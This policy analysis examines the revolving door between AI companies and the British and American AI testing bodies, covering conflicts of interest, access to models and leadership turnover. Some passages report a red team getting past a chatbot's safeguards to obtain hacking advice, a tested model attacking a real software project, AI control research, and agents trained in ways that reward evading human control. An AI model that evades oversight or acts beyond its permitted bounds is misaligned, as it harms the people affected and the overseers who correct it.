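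He sold the shares after becoming chair in June 2023, but at their value that month, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment. He probably gave up a large gain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. A hypothetical £100,000 stake would have grown to £22.5 million over that period, before dilution by later investors.

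Hogarth remained a partner in Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies that the institute might test, and not to pass on what he learned as chair. The sale of his stake in Anthropic removed his direct financial motive to favour the company, but not the good opinion of it that presumably led him to invest. Kwak's theory of cultural capture is about opinions of that kind.

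Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer in 2023. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, replacing Clifford. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would divide her time between the two jobs. In the ozone case, Stephen Andersen similarly both assessed the technology and advised the government that acted on the assessment.

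Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until de Zoete arrived, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and other staff came from universities.

### Pay, powers and access

Staff below the institute's senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". People who accept such a pay cut probably care a great deal about the work, which makes them harder to win over with money. But these stints are temporary, and a tester who expects to apply to a company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

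The AI Security Institute (AISI), which took that name in February 2025, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can also use over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing facilities. These are large resources for a government testing body, but AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Companies voluntarily let it test their models before release.

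Companies also choose what other information to give AISI. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, while AISI says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Without those details, a tester can find out what a model does but will often struggle to explain why.

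The UK government took up the norm that someone other than the developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. METR had already done such testing for Anthropic. In government the practice gained funding, contact with the intelligence agencies and a direct route to ministers, but not legal force.

### Irving's reasons for leaving and what he later changed his mind about

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving explained why he had left company safety work. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that every existing technical approach still had major milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. He believed most people at the companies meant well, but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. He also thought governments could help the companies coordinate on safer choices, and that very few senior researchers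 were working on that.

Irving also had a more personal reason to move. Safety research inside a company makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He believed the benefits often outweighed this risk, but he found the argument "uneasy to live in day to day". Before moving, he consulted many people, and all but one thought he would do more good in government.

At AISI, Irving worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a weak model, the argument might be that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. That argument fails for a stronger model, so the developer has to show that its safeguards would hold or that the model's aims are sound. Irving's team mapped out which arguments could work at which level of ability. His knowledge of company research helped with this work, and also when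 officials asked him to check the wording of the Seoul commitments.

In 2026, as he prepared to leave AISI and start a non-profit research organisation, Irving revised part of this account. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the research worth doing needed access that only a company could provide. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it, somewhat harshly, to the blinders he had acquired at the companies.

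Irving's explanation is that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that requires training at full scale or complete access to a leading model's internal workings. People who do that research can easily come to believe it is the part that matters. Together with shared tastes and some groupthink, this leads company safety teams to consider "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Irving doubts those strategies will be enough and wants independent organisations to try others.

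Irving's view carries some weight because he led two such teams and is criticising his own earlier judgement. He was also about to found an independent research organisation, so he had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If he is right, a government that hires from companies gets their assumptions about which problems deserve attention along with their expertise, and its new staff may not notice those assumptions for years. AISI can give more than £15 million to outside researchers, which would partly remedy this if it funds people who disagree with its own staff.

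### Changes that companies made after AISI's tests

The best evidence that AISI changes what companies do comes from its red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that the team passes its results to the companies, which try to fix the problems and then report back. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

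Most of this evidence comes from AISI itself and concerns specific faults. A company that learns of a way around its filters has good reason to block it, since the fix is fairly cheap and leaving the fault in place risks a scandal. There is no comparable evidence that an AISI result has made a company cancel a release or accept a costly delay.

Irving gives a reason to expect this pattern. Developers agree about some threats, such as the use of chatbots to make biological weapons, and have built defences that AISI can test by trying to break them. They disagree widely about whether and how people might lose control of AI systems. When AISI began research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if its aims were bad, no developer had any such protection in place, so one group of researchers had to invent defences in a simulation for another group to attack.

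OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that review what their AI agents have done. Irving welcomes this but does not claim that AISI caused it. The companies were giving agents more freedom during those years and had their own reasons to watch them. AISI may have shown that the idea was workable, but the timing would be much the same if the companies had come up with it independently.

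AISI's methods have spread more visibly among governments. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, as do independent testing organisations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. These bodies can't serve as independent cases in the cross-country comparison Haas recommended, because their governments were copying the British government.

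Britain would probably have had some kind of testing body without Irving or Leung. Sunak wanted one, company heads had encouraged his concern, and GCHQ already employed people who understood hacking. The recruits from companies probably had less effect on whether the body existed than on how soon it could do work that developers took seriously.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Until 2025, former ministers and senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking a job within two years of leaving government. That year, ACOBA set conditions on two moves to Anthropic. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), from May, covered an external affairs job for Liam Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff. A second *Business Appointment Application* (2025), from September, covered the move by Sunak, a former prime minister.

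| | Booth-Smith | Sunak |
|---|---|---|
| Job at Anthropic | full-time, external affairs | part-time senior adviser |
| Privileged information from office | no use of it, with no end date | the same |
| Lobbying the UK government for Anthropic | none for two years | none for two years |
| Other contact with the UK government for Anthropic | none for two years, unless the government makes the approach | may not start any for two years |
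| Advice on UK government bids and contracts | none for two years | none for two years |
| Advice on policy | none for two years on policies he had specific involvement in | for two years, only strategy, economics and geopolitics that do not conflict with his time in office |
| Contacts in other governments and organisations | no lobbying them for business for two years | no separate condition |

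Each man's two-year limits ran from the day he left government rather than the day he joined Anthropic. When Acoba wrote to Sunak, 14 months had passed, so Sunak's limits had about ten months left. Booth-Smith's had about a year. By the end of summer 2026, only the condition on privileged information still applied to either man.

Acoba also considered whether either job could be a reward for favours done in office and thought this unlikely. Sunak had met Anthropic only in group settings and had taken no decisions specific to the company. Booth-Smith had attended the May 2023 meeting as an observer and said he did not speak. He had also applied for his job through a public advertisement. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

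These conditions address the most obvious abuses, such as a former prime minister telephoning a minister about a contract. However, they apply to individuals, and Anthropic assured Acoba that other staff would handle its dealings with the British government. Those staff could still learn how ministers think by working with a former minister. A former official can explain which arguments persuade the Treasury without revealing confidential information.

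Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian, as The Next Web reported, that such knowledge could weaken the government when it later wanted to urge a company to be cautious. The public evidence on Sunak is mixed. After he took the job at Anthropic, he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", a remark that does not support lighter oversight. But Anthropic has itself called for more regulation, so it did not put him at odds with his employer.

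The government abolished Acoba in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of former officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those of former ministers. Ministers who break the rules may now have to repay their severance pay. Acoba had no such penalty, but the amount is small compared with a technology company's salary.

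### Clifford's two jobs

Clifford stopped advising the prime minister in July 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. A year later he agreed to become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair while working at Anthropic.

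McDonald (2026), writing to Parliament as science minister, said officials learned of the plan on 31 July 2026 and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which covers people still in post. In August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

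The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from certain decisions.

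ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair was about to work for one of its suppliers. ARIA and Anthropic both said he had no part in their commercial discussions, and nobody has produced evidence that he behaved improperly. On 7 September he announced that he would resign as chair, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

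The government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. McDonald's reply of 18 September listed further safeguards for those weeks. ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. McDonald said he was confident in these measures, but also told officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not answer Onwurah's question about where the limit is.

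Withdrawing from decisions works well when a conflict affects only a few that everyone can identify in advance, such as a contract with one supplier, but it suits the chair of a research funder much less. Much of ARIA's research is about AI or depends on it, and under the September terms Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might affect the AI sector in a way that disproportionately helped Anthropic. A chair who followed those terms strictly would miss a good part of the agency's work. He would also meet officials both as the head of a public body and as a company's representative, and no rule about decisions can separate those relationships.

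The government had been stricter with Hogarth, who had to agree to give up his financial interest in Anthropic when he took the job. Officials judged that Clifford could keep his, but the arrangement ended less than a week after MPs learned of it. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI strategy*, objected instead that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. This is closer to Stigler's worry than to Kwak's, because it would harm rival firms even if officials kept their judgement.

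### Secondments from the Tony Blair Institute

Rules about leaving government assume that the person has left. A ban on lobbying former colleagues, for example, has little effect on someone who still works with them. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes such a case. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded the official straight back to the same job.

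The Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology both placed senior staff in the department that made AI policy. Faculty, whose shares Hogarth had sold, also placed an employee there. The department gained experienced people it might not otherwise have found, and in the civil servant's case it kept someone who already knew the programme. But because secondees have an employer to return to, an official who drafts a policy while on secondment has reason to consider how that employer will receive it, even if nobody mentions this.

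These secondments concerned AI policy in general, and there is no sign that they changed how anyone tests a model. They are better evidence of how easily outside organisations could get staff into the department than of what happened to any safety norm.

### Whether voluntary access makes AISI lenient

A testing body that relies on companies' goodwill may hesitate to offend them. It could delay an awkward finding, describe it gently or avoid tests that a company dislikes, and its staff might see each choice as ordinary tact. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress AISI's dependence on this goodwill, though they don't accuse it of leniency. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

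AISI's recent conduct counts against the suspicion. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's own tests. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, and had published its results by 7 September, when Narayan (2026) told Parliament about the incident in *Artificial intelligence update*. In October, AISI published a further analysis of the model's misconduct. The episode also reflected poorly on AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access in the test. Narayan said AISI was tightening its controls.

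AISI could have said much less if it had been anxious to please Anthropic, but it was not contradicting the company, which also published its own critical assessment in October. A harder test would come if AISI considered a model unsafe to release, the company disagreed, and AISI stated its view publicly before the release. No such case has come to light. Because AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a disagreement had occurred.

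AISI has been blunt about the industry as a whole. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI also warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. Such general criticism is easier to publish than a verdict on one company's product, but an institute captured by the industry would be unlikely to volunteer it.

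The most serious threat to AISI's access in 2026 came from the US government. In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the American government would review such models in future.

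Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had by then hired Sunak, Booth-Smith and Clifford, but those ties did not secure the model for British testers.

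The White House withdrew its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, gave some credit to a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. He was guarded about how long the access would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). In early December, the government still maintained in its answer to a parliamentary question that AISI tests the most capable models before their release (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

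*Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, lists the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British law. Such a right would let AISI publish an unwelcome result without fearing that the company would refuse it access next time. It would help less in a dispute like September's, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and British law applies only to what they do in Britain. Parliament could forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company hand over a model against the US government's wishes.

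## Staff moves between the US government and AI companies

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain opened one, but gave it much less funding. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the Department of Commerce had to staff it with "couch change" from its own budget. The unsigned wiki EA Crux Project lists an allocation of $10 million in March 2024, roughly a ninth of what the British institute now spends annually.

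### Borrowing people from universities and charities

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named most of the US AI Safety Institute's leaders in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes the careers of five people. Only one of them, Paul Christiano, had worked for an AI developer. The others came from universities and other parts of government. Britain, by contrast, hired two of its most senior testers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

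Christiano's government job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that threaten national security. Before that, he had started the testing group that became METR, helped to devise responsible scaling policies and advised on them from outside the companies. He had also belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left it when he entered government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He had once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

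Reich started on the same day as Christiano, on loan from Stanford during his sabbatical and at no cost to the government. American law lets a university or foundation pay for someone to work as a full-time federal employee. Reich said that people from other countries often found this mystifying, and that he found it rather strange himself.

The loan gave an office with little money a senior adviser to deal with civil society groups, but only for a limited time. An office that depends on staff on loan has to keep replacing people who have just learned how it works. Reich seriously considered staying after the change of president in January 2025, but he left, partly because he could not tell what would happen to the institute and partly because he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects.

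These people worked on the norm that government should test models before their release. Companies had accepted this norm before any of these people arrived. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments under which developers would let officials test whether new models could help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they could copy themselves. Reich took no part in those talks, but he thought they were easy because companies could say that someone else was checking their models, and might be better protected from liability if a model caused a disaster.

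Christiano and his colleagues probably influenced how good the tests were more than whether they happened. Reich described company "red teaming" as "preposterously immature" and lacking common standards. The institute wanted tests that other people could repeat, which would have given the field some of the shared checks of validity it lacked. It also signed detailed agreements on model access and how test results could be shared. EA Crux Project dates the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to 29 August 2024.

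Reich worried that the public would treat a test as a certificate of safety. A company could mention that the government had examined its model, and a customer might not realise that the examination covered only a few national security dangers. Staff repeatedly said that they did not certify models, but the companies' reputations still benefited whether or not the tests found anything.

### Who pays for the fellows

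Congress also brings in outside experts. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed engineers and scientists with members and committees since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Both programmes address a shortage of expertise, since a congressional office may have a single aide covering technology along with several other subjects.

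In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in influential places, including the Senate Commerce Committee and the Department of Defense. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Critics said that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said that the kind of licensing rules the network favoured would benefit established developers, with which Open Philanthropy had ties. It had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, now works at Anthropic.

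Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows answer to the offices that host them. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that donors were dictating bills, but a weaker one to the charge about attention. A donor who pays for fellows in AI and biosecurity chooses which subjects get a free specialist, and that can affect what Congress discusses even if nobody instructs the fellows. A senator who wants help with automated hiring decisions, for example, may have to find the money herself.

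Members of the network also notice how small it is. When Reich gave his talk at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California, he asked whether Open Philanthropy funded it. Someone told him it probably did, and he said that this was "a good bet" wherever he went. He had served on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

A researcher could test whether the fellows changed policy by comparing offices that had one with similar offices that did not. But offices ask for fellows, so those already worried about catastrophic risk may be the most likely to get one. Haas's comparisons between countries have the same problem. Congress has not enacted the licensing scheme that critics feared in 2023. The closest thing to it came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*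 reports that he put export controls on the company, which effectively created a licensing regime and led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Political conflict explains Lutnick's decision better than any briefing a fellow is likely to have written.

### From safety institute to standards centre

President Donald Trump's administration began by dismissing the institute's purpose. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, an idea close to Stigler's theory.

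In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, told its staff and advisers that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government (NIST, 2025).

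Much of the testing continued under the new name. The table compares the original commitments and posts with the work that NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* advertised in December 2025. The notice lists only examples of CAISI's work, so a missing item may have become less prominent rather than been dropped.

| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | voluntary, by agreement with each company | the same |
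| Dangers tested | biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying | cyberattacks, biology, chemistry |
| Guidance for companies | on testing and on reducing risks | voluntary standards, mostly on security and measurement |
| Outside groups | a senior adviser for civil society | industry's "primary point of contact" |
| Foreign models | not a stated aim | comparison with US models, and tests for political bias |

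Reich had predicted in March 2025 that the institute's narrow focus would protect it, because a Republican administration had as much reason as a Democratic one to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He reported that most of the staff hired under President Joe Biden were still there and that no company had withdrawn. This supports Haas's view that ideas last once they become posts and procedures. The case is a harder test of that view than most, because the new government disliked the idea's name and could have closed the office without asking Congress. However, the practices that survived were also the ones that companies and security agencies already wanted.

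The wider aims were less secure. Reich had hoped the institute would help AI researchers develop professional duties like those of doctors or lawyers. In its notice, CAISI asks for measurement specialists, software engineers and biologists but does not mention that aim.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave CAISI seventeen new tasks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Commerce Department then deleted a web page about the agreements without explanation. In June the White House asked companies in an executive order to hand over new models 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. This gives testers more time than they had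 under an agreement with no fixed period, but companies can legally refuse.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had co-written MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of what language models know.

Reports differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked somebody else while he was still onboarding. According to Slashdot's summary, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Washington Post reported that he began work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday.

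Both reports could be right about the dates, because new federal employees often spend their first week on paperwork. According to a note on Mitchell's article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI, which is closer to the Post's account. The reports conflict more seriously over who made the decision and why. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Post's anonymous sources said that White House officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic.

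Anthropic had by then refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most dangerous product, at the time, even though another part of the government apparently would not employ a man who had worked at the company.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and praised his scientific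 leadership, but did not mention a short term.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), became CAISI's acting director only a few weeks after becoming director of NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ANSI (2026), the American standards body, still listed Raman as acting director in early September, and no permanent appointment had become public.

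Authority over AI was meanwhile moving to the White House. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar and put him in charge of a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, reports that the force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI. Companies may start to care more about their standing with the force than with CAISI's testers.

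Turnover in CAISI's leadership did not stop its testing. CAISI signed its three new agreements within two weeks of Burns's removal, and Fall held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute over Anthropic's models. Turnover is more likely to do harm when a test result is inconvenient. A director who expects to be replaced has little standing to tell a cabinet secretary that a model needs another month of work, and no statute backs CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk.

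### When a company tie disqualifies an expert

There is a reasonable argument against having a recent Anthropic employee run CAISI, because the director deals with every leading developer, holds their confidential information and evaluates their models. Burns could have withdrawn from decisions about his two former employers, but those companies make many of the models that most need testing, so he would have been of limited use as director. Matt Clifford's safeguards at ARIA failed for the same reason.

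Judging by the available reports, officials seem to have objected to Burns's connection with a company that had quarrelled with the president, rather than to a possible conflict of interest. He had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody is reported to have minded that. If officials had feared a conflict of interest, they could have asked what shares he held, required him to sell them, or given him a technical post without authority over the agreements.

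A ban on recent employees of all developers would deprive the government of expertise but at least treat the companies alike. Excluding only people from companies that are out of favour doesn't protect the public from regulatory capture, because the favoured companies keep their ties to government. It also gives researchers a reason to avoid government, because someone who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI for a federal job cannot know whether the White House will be fighting their former employer by the time the job begins.

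This expertise is hard to get any other way. If a developer reports that its new model failed a test of hacking skill, someone who has trained such models will ask how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use, and whether further training would have brought out the ability. An experienced science administrator can learn to ask these questions or have CAISI's staff ask them, but the director needs to recognize evasive answers and decide which disagreements with a company are worth having.

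Five months after Burns left, CAISI allowed a much closer tie. On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, while still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all government matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he can no longer help the government with testing, the subject he knew best.

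An adviser can recuse himself more easily than a director can, which is one legitimate reason to treat the two men differently. But Burns had left Anthropic, while Christiano was taking on a current duty to OpenAI. It is hard to find a conflict-of-interest rule on company ties that would explain how the administration treated both men.

### Christiano on OpenAI's board

Christiano is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's company board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the company and its non-profit. His influence will come mainly through the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

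In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he thought AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce systems far beyond human ability within months. He also thought that the way developers train their agents can reward them for evading human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make the risk acceptable, and he wanted to help OpenAI improve.

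He also wrote that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible precaution, because his name gives OpenAI some credibility whatever he does there. Outsiders can judge his appointment the same way. If his committee delays a model or makes OpenAI publish an unwelcome finding, he will have brought something valuable from government into the company.

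So far the public evidence is limited to his statements. In November, two months after joining, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. He also said of some of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates may not cover the same event, but he had plainly become more worried and was no more discreet than before. His outspokenness suggests that OpenAI wanted more than a respectable name on its board.

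Financial News reported the criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, and noted that the appointment might also strengthen safety work. It could do both. Christiano knows how CAISI tests models and what its staff find convincing, and he brings that knowledge to OpenAI's board even though he is recused from government work.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, moved to Anthropic in 2025, the year after her office signed its agreement to test the company's models. She leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI in fields such as health and education. There is no public evidence that she treated the company leniently in office. Her new job has little to do with testing, so her move is a poor example of a safety practice passing into a company. Her knowledge of how the government set up its testing programme may still be useful there.

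### Counting the Biden officials

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that scrutinises appointments to the executive branch, identified more than 100 senior Biden staff who had joined the AI industry (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). A companion article, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, a defence and data contractor.

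Those four companies account for 48 people, fewer than half the total. The rest are spread across a broadly defined industry that includes chip makers, lobbying associations, consultancies with AI clients, and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. A former Treasury official at a venture capital fund therefore counts the same as a former White House adviser at OpenAI. This broad definition suits a study of the industry's political influence, but it is little help in identifying who might affect the testing of frontier models. The 36 people counted for OpenAI and Anthropic are a better starting point for that, though most of them probably don't work on testing either.

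The researchers found their cases by searching for former officials who now work at AI companies, then checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. These checks can confirm that each move happened, but the count has no comparison group, so it cannot show that such moves are unusually common.

The tracker does not include the share of departing officials who joined banks and law firms, or the share who joined technology companies after earlier administrations, so its count of moves to AI firms is hard to put in context. If, hypothetically, 4,000 senior officials left with the Biden administration and 100 joined AI firms, that would be 2.5 per cent. The AI industry would look like a minor destination if 10 per cent joined banks and law firms, but the rise would be striking if only 0.5 per cent had joined technology companies after earlier administrations. The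 tracker may also miss people who keep their careers off the internet, so the true number joining AI firms could be higher.

Timing also matters, because a change of party forces nearly all political appointees to find new work at once, and in 2025 the AI companies were hiring quickly and paying well. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration also pushed out career officials who might have stayed, but argues that there are plenty of jobs outside AI and government relations, and that choosing to help AI companies gain political power is revealing. It says it wants to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, especially on AI policy and procurement. That argument is about what the officials might do later, which the count can't show. Studies of job moves in other regulated industries are a better guide.

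The article names thirteen people at the four companies, and none has a job described as testing models or designing safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Katrina Mulligan, a former Defense Department official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up an AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Two former State Department officials handle public policy at Meta, and a third manages its Child Safety Project. The group chose these examples to support an argument about political power, so the full list may differ.

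Companies have other ways to buy access. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on its own federal lobbying between January and June 2026 and another $1.54 million on outside lobbyists. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and $660,000, respectively. Raimondo, who appointed the institute's leaders, now helps to run RAISE US, a non-profit that partners with both companies and promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may replace.

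### Trump officials and intelligence officers

The tracker covers only Democrats, but in 2026 companies were also hiring from the administration in power and from Trump's first term. In February, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. The appointment came after a public quarrel between the company and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). Liddell offered business experience as well as contacts, having been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors.

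In June, OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball had helped write the AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI, the office that tests OpenAI's models, its seventeen tasks. OpenAI therefore employs someone who knows what the White House wanted from CAISI. Cuéllar made a similar move to Anthropic from the group that advised California's governor.

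*美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), reports that Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, joined Anthropic in September to work on computing strategy. OpenAI confirmed around the start of October that it had hired Thomas Lind, who had handled AI policy for the national cyber director. Michelle Nie Duncan, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the companies knew how many tools the administration could use against them, from procurement to export controls, and that they had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's troubles.

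Companies have also recruited from the intelligence services and the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that watch its own employees. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025.

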